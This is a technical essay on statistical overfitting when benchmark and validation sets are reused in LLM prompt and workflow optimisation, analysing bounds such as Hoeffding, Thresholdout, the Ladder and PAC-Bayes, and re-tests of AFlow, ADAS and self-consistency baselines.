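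The inflation returns when people use test scores to make choices. Suppose a team runs its optimiser five times, tests all five pipelines on 131 problems and reports the best score. If each pipeline's true accuracy is 90% and the errors are independent, the reported score will be about 3 points too high on average. A team that looks at the test score, changes the search settings and tries again is also selecting on the test set. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the best observed score from the performance to expect on fresh data after rerunning the whole tuning procedure.

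Selection also happens across papers and companies, because readers pay most attention to the top of a leaderboard. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect for 14 benchmarks by resampling. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew a random sample of about 270 of the 500 tasks, ranked all 173 systems on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled the average excess down to match the size of the full benchmark. Because every system is scored on the same sample, this method preserves any correlation between systems.

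The two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that luck contributed 0.9 points of this. If all 173 systems had been equally good with independent errors, luck would have contributed about 5 points. The estimate is much smaller because the systems differ in quality and share some errors. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a set of only 50 tasks.

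### A limit for many candidates, and why feedback breaks it

These averages don't say how bad the error could be in an unlucky case. For one pipeline chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that its score is more than ε away from its true accuracy at no more than 2·exp(−2ε²n). For K pipelines, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most K times as large. Setting 2K·exp(−2ε²n) equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives

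√(ln(2K/d) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − d, all K scores are within this distance of their true accuracies. For 20 candidates, 123 items and d = 5%, the distance is 16.5 points. That is about twice the expected excess, partly because the bound holds for any accuracy and any correlation between candidates. With 1,000 items, the distance falls to 5.8 points. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching only 26.7 points for a million candidates on 123 items.

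The argument assumes that all K candidates are written before any are scored. Most optimisers use earlier scores to write later candidates, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the data. A search may run only 20 candidates, but different scores would have led to different candidates. A score on 123 items can take 124 values, and each value could lead to a different next candidate. The bound has to cover every candidate the search could have written, and that number multiplies with each round.

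*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that inflates a competition leaderboard score. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits 1,000 random lists of answers, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. By a rough calculation, the best single list scores 52.6% and the combined list about 61%. On new labels, the combined list would get about half right. The combined list's inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the inflation from picking the best of many lists written in advance grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm.

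Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of 10,000 more, kept back for checking. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. The standard error with 10,000 examples is half a percentage point, so chance variation in a single score can't explain the difference.

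Prompt optimisers usually extract much less from a validation set than these procedures do. Reusing the set can even make a loop less likely to accept a change, because once a lucky candidate has become the current best, its inflated score is harder to beat. Hu and Tang suggest that this is why scores overstated the gains from later changes in their loops by less than the model for fresh items predicts. With 16 items, the overstatement was 5.2 points against a predicted 9.7. The inflation still accumulated, reaching 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds.

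### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a holdout set safely, by putting a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the data. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout set only through the program. In the terms of a tuning loop, it works like this:

1. The analyst submits a candidate.
2. The program computes the candidate's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
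3. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus a small random number.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, the candidate has probably overfitted the training set. The program returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
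6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The random numbers ensure that no single holdout item affects the answers much, a property known as differential privacy. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same group, had shown that this property limits overfitting, because an analyst who learns almost nothing about individual items can't fit a candidate to them. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related program that gives only yes-or-no answers.

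Dwork and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with Thresholdout, using less noise than their proof requires, and the answers were off by up to 4 points instead of 13. The proof is of little use for small benchmarks. Its constants imply that keeping 100 answers within 10 points of the truth, with 95% probability, takes about 1.4 million holdout items, even with a budget of one.

### The Ladder

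Blum and Hardt's method is simpler, because a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. The organiser chooses a step size, say 3 points, and the leaderboard then follows these rules:

1. Score each new submission on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than the step, round the new score to a multiple of the step and release it.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

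Suppose the best released score is 63%. A submission that scores 65% gets the reply 63%, so its author can't tell whether it scored slightly above 63% or far below it. A submission that scores 67% gets the reply 66%, which becomes the new best.

These rules limit how much participants can learn. With a step of 3 points, the released score can rise at most about 33 times between 0% and 100%, and all other replies repeat the previous score. This allows far fewer possible sequences of replies than a leaderboard that shows every score, so there are far fewer candidates that a participant could write in response. Blum and Hardt count these candidates and apply the Hoeffding argument to all of them. The resulting error is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of items and grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

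This guarantee is also useless for 123 items, because with a step of 10 points and 20 submissions it allows an error of more than 50 points. Blum and Hardt also give a practical version that sets the step from the data, requiring a new submission to beat the old best by at least one standard error of their item-by-item difference. This version held up well against the majority-vote attack, although it has no proof.

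The Ladder may also explain why reusing a test set often does less harm than the theory allows. Someone who checks the test set only to see whether a new system is clearly better than the old one follows much the same rules as the Ladder. The protection weakens when many participants work on the same items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one participant holds several accounts, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research groups that tune on the same suite and read each other's papers are in a similar position.

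Both methods also need someone to control access to the items. HumanEval and GSM8K are public, so anyone can compute exact scores on them as often as they like. The methods could work for a hidden test set such as HotpotQA's, or in a tuning program that hides the validation scores from the model that writes the candidates.

### Why short prompts may generalise from little data

Another line of theory suggests less overfitting when the candidates are prompts. A short instruction can hold little information about particular validation items, and one to which a language model already assigns high probability can hold even less. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of results from learning theory, express this idea as a formula.

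Before looking at the data, assign every possible prompt h a probability P(h), called the prior. A language model can supply it, since it gives a probability to any text. In a common form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − d, the true error rate of a prompt is at most its error rate on the n tuning items plus

√((−ln P(h) + ln(n/d)) / (2n))

The term −ln P(h) replaces the number of candidates in the earlier bound. It is small for short, natural prompts and large for long or strange ones. Because the prior covers every prompt the optimiser could write, the bound still holds when later prompts depend on earlier scores.

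With 200 items, d = 5% and a short prompt with −ln P(h) = 20, the margin is about 27 points. For an instruction of 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of about one in seven, −ln P(h) is nearly 1,200. The margin is then over 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 27 points would take more than 8,000 items. The page-long instructions that GEPA writes may well generalise, but this theory doesn't explain why.

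Akinwande and colleagues (2023) obtained close bounds for prompts on image tasks with thousands of examples. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) wanted useful bounds from a few hundred. Their task was to label online comments as hate speech or not, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the base model. They gave the language model a sentence explaining that the prompt was for detecting hate speech, which makes suitable prompts more likely and so lowers −ln P(h). They then had an optimiser look for the prompt with the lowest bound instead of the highest accuracy. The bounds below all assume 160 examples and hold with 90% probability, so they can be compared.

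| Prompt | −ln P(h) | Error on tuning items | Error on test items | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| written by hand: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| tuned for accuracy: a long question listing religion, race and other traits | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| tuned for a low bound: "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The prompt tuned for accuracy did best on the tuning items but lost that lead on the test items, as expected from selection overfitting. The shortest prompt had the lowest test error of the three, but the confidence intervals overlap, so its advantage may be due to chance. The upper bound on its error is 46.8%, far above its actual error of 11.2% and only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task. Madras and colleagues say the bound isn't low enough to be useful yet.

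The guarantee also depends on assumptions that benchmark tuning can break. The items must be independent draws from one pool, and the prior must not depend on the items that measure the error. Madras and colleagues also tried a prior tuned on prompts from an earlier search, but their theorem permits this only if the prior comes from a separate part of the data. A language model trained on the benchmark could violate this condition unnoticed, because it might give a high probability to a prompt that fits those items. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound covers only new items from the same pool, so it can't rule out benchmark-specific fit.

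## Published workflow searches and later re-tests

AFlow and ADAS, the two optimisers that rewrite a pipeline's code, both beat every hand-designed pipeline in their own papers. Some of the gains are far too large to be due to chance, while others amount to only a handful of extra problems solved. In 2026, another group re-ran both optimisers on harder benchmarks and found that self-consistency, a much simpler baseline that asks the model the same question five times and takes the majority answer, usually did better.

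### How AFlow searches

AFlow uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. The search builds a tree of options and mostly extends the branches that have scored well. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow written in Python, and each new workflow changes one thing in the workflow before it.

The base model and its settings stay fixed. The optimiser can rewrite the prompts and the code, and use ready-made building blocks called operators. The Ensemble operator collects several answers and picks the most consistent one. The Programmer operator writes and runs Python code to work out an answer. The Test operator runs a program on test cases and asks the model to fix it if it fails.

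Zhang and colleagues ran the search as follows:

1. They split the items at random, with a fifth for validation and four fifths for testing.
2. They ran a blank workflow, a single model call without a prompt, five times on the validation items. They kept the items whose scores varied most between runs.
3. The optimiser picks a workflow to change, usually one of the three best so far. The blank workflow always stays in the draw.
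4. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the workflow, the record of earlier changes to it, and logs of its answers next to the expected ones. It then makes one change.
5. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation set and records the average score.
6. The cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. It stops early if the top three workflows stay the same for five rounds.

The draw in step 3 gives workflow i, with score sᵢ, the probability

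λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of workflows in the draw and s_max is the best score. The first term guarantees every workflow a minimum chance, and α controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose λ is 0.2, α is 0.4 and three workflows score 55, 53 and 49 percentage points. Their chances are then about 59%, 30% and 11%. (These are the values in the paper's main text. Its appendix swaps them.)

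Step 2 makes the validation scores hard to compare with the test scores. Suppose the blank workflow always solves 80 of 100 validation items, always fails 10, and solves the other 10 about half the time. A new workflow that always solves those last 10 raises the score on all 100 items from 85% to 90%, but raises the score on those 10 alone from 50% to 100%. A large difference between validation and test gains could therefore come from the choice of items, without any selection overfitting.

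The five runs in step 5 reduce the noise from variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from which items happen to be in the validation set. On HumanEval, that set has at most 33 problems.

The pseudocode in Zhang and colleagues' appendix returns the workflow with the highest average validation score, so the published procedure does not use the test set for selection. *AFlow Optimizer*, EvoAgentX's guide to its own version of the program, describes the same default, although users can choose to test other rounds. Zhang and colleagues plotted test scores over the course of their GSM8K search, so they had seen test scores for more than one workflow, but nothing in the paper suggests that they used those scores to choose one.

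### One search, round by round

Zhang and colleagues also published the log of a search on MATH. All its scores are multiples of 1/595, which fits five runs on 119 problems. A fifth of their 617 MATH problems is about 123, so step 2 removed hardly any items here, and the validation and test scores are roughly comparable.

The blank workflow scored 48.7% on validation, and the best workflow, from round 5, scored 55.1%, a gain of 6.4 points. On the test set, a direct call to the base model scored 48.6%, and AFlow's final workflow scored 56.2%, a gain of 7.6 points. If the logged validation scores and the test result come from the same search, the gain was 1.2 points smaller on validation than on test, so there is no sign of selection overfitting.

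The individual scores in the log are also noisy. Three times, the optimiser added an Ensemble step to the round 2 workflow and described the change in almost the same words. The resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 47.2% and 52.4%. The optimiser may have written the step differently each time, but the spread is nearly as large as the gain from the whole search. Three other candidates scored zero, presumably because their code crashed.

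### AFlow's gains in numbers of problems

The main comparison used GPT-4o mini as the base model. Each score is an average of three runs on the test items, measured as F1 for the two question-answering suites and as the percentage of problems solved for the rest. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | DROP | Average |
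|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Chain-of-thought | 88.6 | 71.8 | 92.4 | 48.8 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 74.7 |
| Self-consistency, 5 answers | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| MedPrompt | 91.6 | 73.6 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 78.0 | 75.3 |
| MultiPersona | 89.3 | 73.6 | 92.8 | 50.8 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Self-Refine | 87.8 | 69.8 | 89.6 | 46.1 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
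| ADAS, re-run | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 80.6 | 80.3 |

The paper's abstract gives AFlow's average improvement over earlier methods as 5.7%. This is the relative increase from self-consistency's score of 76.0 to AFlow's 80.3, a difference of 4.3 percentage points.

On four fifths of HumanEval, about 131 problems, AFlow's 94.7% is 124 solved and self-consistency's 91.6% is 120, a difference of four. An exact paired test uses only the problems that one pipeline solved and the other failed, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly. In the case most favourable to AFlow, it would have solved four problems that self-consistency failed and failed none that self-consistency solved, giving a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If the split were six to two in AFlow's favour, p would be 0.29.

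This calculation ignores the averaging over three runs, which reduces the noise in each result but doesn't add test problems. The comparison with a direct call gives stronger evidence, because AFlow solves ten more problems. Even if AFlow alone solved 15 problems and the direct call alone solved 5, p would be 0.04.

The self-consistency baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. Zhang and colleagues set GPT-4o mini's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. If the baseline used the same setting, its five answers would often have been nearly identical, so voting among them would have made little difference.

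The gains on MBPP and MATH are much larger. On MATH, AFlow leads self-consistency by 5.8 points, or about 29 of roughly 494 test problems. On MBPP, it leads by 9.8 points on a test set of several hundred problems. Both gains are unlikely to be due to chance. However, AFlow's workflows on these suites can run code, and the hand-designed methods in the table normally can't. The MATH workflow computes an answer with Programmer, and in the published log, adding that step alone raised the validation score from 48.7% to 52.4%.

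The MBPP workflow writes three programs, picks one, runs it through Test and repairs it if it fails. On HumanEval, Test uses the public test cases, presumably the examples in the function descriptions. MBPP has no separate public tests, so Zhang and colleagues gave Test the first of the three test cases used to score each problem. That test case also shows the expected form of the result, which the description may not. The 9.8 points therefore combine the benefits of the search and of seeing a test.

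A fairer baseline would use the same test-and-retry step without any search. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tried this on HumanEval a few months earlier, in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They compared elaborate coding agents with simple pipelines that call the model again whenever its program fails the example tests in the problem description. One pipeline raised the temperature slightly with each retry, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Costs differed by almost a factor of 100 between pipelines of similar accuracy. The models in that comparison are now old, but AFlow's results table has no such baseline.

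Part of AFlow's gain on HotpotQA comes from answer formatting. Its workflow collects three answers, picks the most consistent, and tells the model to reply with only the name or short phrase. Zhang and colleagues name formatting as a factor in these scores. Self-consistency, which votes without reformatting, gained only 0.8 points of F1 over a direct call, while AFlow gained 5.4. Most of the difference probably comes from shorter answers, which makes it a fit to this particular benchmark.

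### ADAS and its archive

ADAS keeps an archive of agents instead of a tree. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the archive starts with hand-designed agents such as chain-of-thought, self-consistency and a debate between several model calls. In each round, GPT-4 receives the whole archive with its scores, proposes an interestingly different agent and writes its code. It then reviews the code twice for novelty and mistakes. ADAS runs the agent on the validation items, and GPT-4 gets up to five attempts to fix any errors. The new agent joins the archive whatever its score, because a weak agent may contain an idea that a later one can use.

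The search ran for 25 rounds on ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, and for 30 rounds on each of the other benchmarks. MGSM has school mathematics problems in several languages, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. GPT-3.5 was the base model. The scores are F1 for DROP and accuracy for the others, with 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Validation items | Test items | Runs per item | Best hand-designed agent | Best ADAS agent |
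|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 20 | 60 | 5 | 8.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 3.9 |
| DROP | 128 | 800 | 1 | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
| MGSM | 128 | 800 | 1 | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU | 128 | 800 | 1 | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| GPQA | 32 | 166 | 5 | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

Hu and colleagues computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results many times and measuring how much the average varies. The ARC interval of ±3.9 is the width that 300 independent answers would give. But the 300 answers are five attempts at each of 60 puzzles, and an agent that fails a puzzle once will often fail it again. If the agent always got the same result on a given puzzle, the interval would be ±8.7. The true width is between these two values. The GPQA interval has the same problem.

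The ARC result also has a selection problem. Hu and colleagues ran every agent from the search on the test puzzles and published the best score. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ADAS team confirmed this when asked. Picking the best test score inflates the result, which an untouched test set would prevent. If 25 agents all had a true accuracy of 10% and made independent errors, the best would score about 13.4% on 300 independent answers, close to the 13.7% in the table.

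Selection can't explain the results on DROP and MGSM. Even if Hu and colleagues had picked the best of 30 equally good agents on the 800 MGSM test items, its score would be only about 3.6 points too high on average. Their agent beat the best hand-designed one by 14.4 points. The leads on MMLU and GPQA are 3.7 and 3.0 points, which selection or noise could produce.

Hu and colleagues then tested the winning agents on other benchmarks and with a different base model. The best MGSM agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent, and 31.2% against 18.0% on GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers. Agents from the mathematics search also beat the hand-designed ones by up to 6.1 points on DROP, but did slightly worse on GPQA. With GPT-4 as the base model, one of the top ARC agents scored 37.0%, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-designed agents. This agent's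 advantage is probably real, because lucky answers from GPT-3.5 would not recur with GPT-4, although both models were tested on the same puzzles.

The GSM8K comparison depends on a weak baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-3.5 scored only 34.9% in the ADAS tests, while a one-step GPT-3.5 program in Khattab and colleagues' experiments reached 61.7% once the optimiser had added worked examples. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the model versions may differ, but a better baseline prompt might remove a good part of ADAS's 25.9-point lead.

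### When a rival re-runs the method

ADAS looks much worse in Zhang and colleagues' table, where it scored lower than a single direct call on five of the six benchmarks, all except DROP. On MBPP it scored 18 points lower.

In the same table, chain-of-thought scored 48.8% on MATH, and the agent from the ADAS search scored 35.4%. This is strange because ADAS normally starts with chain-of-thought in its archive, and a search that can fall back on its starting agents should rarely finish 13 points below one of them. Perhaps the re-run did not allow that fallback, or the code that connected ADAS to the new benchmarks had faults. The agents themselves could also be poor. The best ADAS agent for HotpotQA in the re-run includes a step meant to retrieve facts from a knowledge base, but there is no knowledge base, and the step only calls the same model again.

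When researchers re-run another team's method as a baseline, its score also depends on how well they set it up. They know their own system well and have a strong incentive to fix its problems, but they often run a rival's system on default settings. AFlow's 19.5% lead over ADAS is therefore weaker evidence than its lead over a direct model call, which is hard to set up incorrectly.

AFlow also did poorly when Jwalapuram and colleagues re-ran it alongside ADAS. With GPT-4o and GPT-5 on five benchmarks, ADAS scored below a single chain-of-thought answer in nine of ten comparisons, and AFlow did so in eight. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AFlow scored 0% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, where a single answer scored 28.7%. A score of exactly zero looks more like a failure to produce usable output than the result of a poor workflow.

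### Six automatic systems against five samples and a vote

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that design multi-agent pipelines, in which several model calls have different roles and pass results to one another. AFlow and ADAS search for a design beforehand. DyLAN selects agents from a team while it works on a question, and MAS-Zero designs a new arrangement for every question. MaAS and MAS-Orchestra train a controller that chooses the pipeline's building blocks.

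The researchers used GPQA Diamond, mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SWE-bench Lite, and BrowseComp-Plus, which asks research questions about a fixed collection of documents. They avoided the old small suites, which leave strong models little room to improve. Some of the results with GPT-5 are below, with the total cost, including any search, in brackets.

| System | GPQA Diamond | HLE mathematics | SWE-bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
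|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought answer | 87.1% ($7) | 29.9% ($34) | 43.9% ($15) | 83.3% ($13) |
| Self-consistency, 5 answers | 87.4% ($46) | 33.9% ($116) | 57.1% ($286) | 83.9% ($67) |
| AFlow | 84.1% ($275) | 32.7% ($785) | 39.1% ($998) | 75.8% ($190) |
| ADAS | 85.2% ($832) | 34.6% ($847) | 27.2% ($125) | 67.6% ($650) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8% ($637) | 38.2% ($1,288) | 45.5% ($998) | 71.6% ($1,370) |
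| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5% ($42) | 37.6% ($147) | 41.8% ($84) | 77.9% ($87) |

Self-consistency did better than all four systems on three of the benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, AFlow cost six times as much as self-consistency and ADAS eighteen times as much, and both scored lower.

HLE mathematics is the exception. MAS-Zero beat self-consistency by 4.3 points at eleven times the cost, and MAS-Orchestra beat it by 3.7 points at about 1.25 times the cost. On the 168-problem test set, these leads are about seven and six problems. DyLAN gained 6 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only in a single run. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that elaborate pipelines help only when the base model is strong enough to use them, since GPT-4o gained nothing from any of the systems on these problems.

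Jwalapuram and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that self-consistency consistently wins. On GPQA Diamond with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, DyLAN scored 75.7% for $0.90, while self-consistency scored 71.5% for $1.90. The baselines also had an advantage because the researchers measured them several times, alongside the different systems, and reported the best score. This selection on the test set could account for leads of a point or two, but not for the 18-point lead over AFlow on SWE-bench Lite.

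### Workflows that turn into voting

The researchers also read the workflows that the optimisers produced. Seven of AFlow's 14 final workflows only ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. This is self-consistency, the same method as the five-answer baseline but with fewer answers, and the search had used thousands of model calls to arrive at it. Four of the seven scored below the baseline.

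The set-up made this outcome likely. Jwalapuram and colleagues gave AFlow only three operators (a plain call, a chain-of-thought call and Ensemble) and left out Programmer and Test, which had contributed to its original gains on mathematics and code. They also used only 32 validation items per benchmark, so few that an optimiser can hardly distinguish a good workflow from a lucky one. The re-test is good evidence about AFlow with these settings, but it doesn't show that a search with better tools and more data would produce the same result.

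ADAS's agents showed a similar pattern. On GPQA Diamond, agents with a self-consistency step averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the average of all agents, and other forms of coordination added almost nothing. Validation scores often peaked early in the search and then fell. Hu and colleagues had reported steady progress on ARC, and Jwalapuram and colleagues suspect the difference comes from selecting on the test set.

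In DyLAN, the agents have different expert roles and can discuss their answers. With GPT-5, they agreed immediately on more than 90% of the questions and had nothing to discuss. The roles did not help either, as a team of identical general assistants scored 54.4% and a team of a physicist, a chemist and a biologist scored 53.4%. MAS-Zero has a model choose among the answers from its designs. With GPT-4o, the model chose the plain chain-of-thought answer, which was listed first, in over 45% of cases. Fewer than 15% of the final answers came from designs made in later search rounds, although the user paid for all of them.

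### Where a designed workflow helps

A well-designed workflow does help on some tasks. Jwalapuram and colleagues built such a task from tables of share prices and lists of trades by several investors. The pipeline must determine which investor could first have reached a certain profit. It has to find the right trades in a long text, calculate each investor's profit, work out the price each one needs, and compare the dates.

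The researchers then designed a pipeline for this task by hand. One model call extracts the names and targets, others look up the prices and do the calculations for each investor separately, and Python code makes the final comparison. With GPT-5, this pipeline solved 96.5% of 588 problems for $555, while self-consistency solved 57.0% for $478. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 36.1% and the cost fell by almost two thirds. GPT-4o hardly improved, because it kept making mistakes in the individual steps.

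The same people wrote the task and the pipeline, so this is close to a best case. It still shows that a workflow can add far more than voting. The automatic systems missed most of that gain. The best of them beat self-consistency by about 6 points with GPT-5, and AFlow's score was almost identical to the baseline's. The optimisers had only 16 validation problems, which may partly explain the small gains.

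AFlow also reduced costs. On HumanEval, its workflow for GPT-4o mini cost $0.05 for the whole test set, compared with $0.18 for self-consistency. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same workflow on DeepSeek-V2.5, it solved 93.9% of the problems for $0.03. A direct call to GPT-4o solved the same share for $0.64.

Those prices exclude the cost of the search. Twenty rounds of five runs on 33 problems would cost roughly $1.30 at the final workflow's price, plus the optimiser's own calls. Someone with thousands of similar problems would soon recover that money, but a researcher who runs the test set once would not. This partly explains why AFlow looks so expensive in Jwalapuram and colleagues' figures.

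The workflow for GPT-4o mini also raised the scores of stronger models, GPT-4o from 93.9% to 96.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 90.8% to 95.4%. Each model solved only two more problems than it did with self-consistency. A workflow that AFlow had tuned for DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8% on GPT-4o mini, one problem fewer than self-consistency. These results suggest that the workflows are not specific to one base model. Every test used the same HumanEval problems, so the results don't show whether the workflows help with other kinds of programming.

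### The splits still in use

Newer papers have kept many of these arrangements. Jwalapuram and colleagues' 2026 re-test divides GPQA Diamond into 32 validation and 166 test questions, as Hu and colleagues did in 2024. It also uses 32 validation items for each of the three other public benchmarks. Each validation question therefore changes the validation score by 3.1 points, which leaves a lot of room for selection overfitting. HumanEval is still in use in 2026, both for small models and for comparing ways of arranging model calls.

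AFlow's data spread in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP, and only the hardest problems from four MATH topics. They replaced the published splits of GSM8K and MBPP with their own, using a fifth of the data for validation and the rest for testing. GSM8K scores on this split are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the official test set.

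Zhang and colleagues offer the data for download with their code, and the program defaults to the paper's 20 rounds and five validation runs. EvoAgentX uses HumanEval as the worked example in its guide. These resources make it easy to repeat the experiments and compare new optimisers with AFlow. But later groups can also tune on the same 33 HumanEval problems and report results on the same 131, so the field as a whole may be selecting on the test set.

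## Experiments that compare tuning scores with held-out scores

Several groups directly measured the gap between validation and test scores in 2025 and 2026, mostly for tuned prompts. Only some of their tasks are mathematical, and none of the groups tuned on HumanEval or MBPP, so the results apply to coding pipelines only by analogy.

### Seventeen edited prompts

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) tests RFDPO, an optimiser in which GPT-5 rewrites prompts for GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 Mini. Of its five benchmarks, only AIME is entirely mathematics. Mitra and Mahmud also tuned prompts separately for six MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and econometrics. The other three tasks are deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay, writing replies that obey constraints such as a word count (IFBench), and rewording private requests so that they reveal no personal details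 (PUPA).

In each run, GPT-5 makes up to three rewrites. It reads every right and wrong answer on a development set and, from the second round, every validation answer that its last rewrite changed, so the validation set also serves partly as a development set. The validation set has 14 to 32 items, and the test set has 30 to 66.

Seventeen of the 19 runs ended with an edited prompt. On average, these prompts gained 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to test. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of the 17 runs. Test accuracy also rose in nine of those 12, and in the other three it fell by one item.

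| Benchmark | Base model | Validation change | Test change | Test items | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 38 | 7 | 3 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 42 | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 42 | 12 | 2 |
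| Hearsay | GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 49 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 49 | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 393 | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 393 | 17 | 8 |

The validation-test gap ranged from −9.5 to +18.0 points in single runs. The average gap of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 2.0 if the runs are independent, so it could be due to chance alone.

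The average gap was 1.2 points in the nine runs that returned the rewrite with the best validation score, and 4.3 points in the eight that returned the last rewrite regardless of its score. Selection overfitting should produce a larger gap in the first group, but with so few runs the difference could also be due to chance.

### Recoveries, regressions and churn

Mitra and Mahmud call an item a recovery if the edit turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. The net change is recoveries minus regressions, and the churn is their sum. On the hearsay task with GPT-4.1 Mini, there were seven recoveries and six regressions, so the score rose by only one point, from 35 to 36 out of 49, with a churn of 13.

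Churn helps judge whether a gain is real. If an edit has no real effect, each changed answer is as likely to be a recovery as a regression, and the net change has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the churn. The AIME test had a churn of 7, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 problems, and the prompt had a net loss of one problem. Its validation gain of two problems out of 32, from five recoveries and three regressions, could easily be chance too. This run is therefore little evidence of overfitting, even though the validation score rose and the test score fell.

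Some of the gains are much harder to attribute to chance. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the exact paired test gives p = 0.013 on IFBench (12 recoveries, 2 regressions) and p = 0.002 on PUPA (10 recoveries, no regressions). On both benchmarks, the test gain was larger than the validation gain.

Part of the change in item results comes from the base model, which may answer the same prompt differently on another run. When Mitra and Mahmud re-ran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench test items, one result changed, compared with ten after they edited the prompt. GPT-4o mini solved four of the 30 AIME problems in one run and three in a later run with the same prompt.

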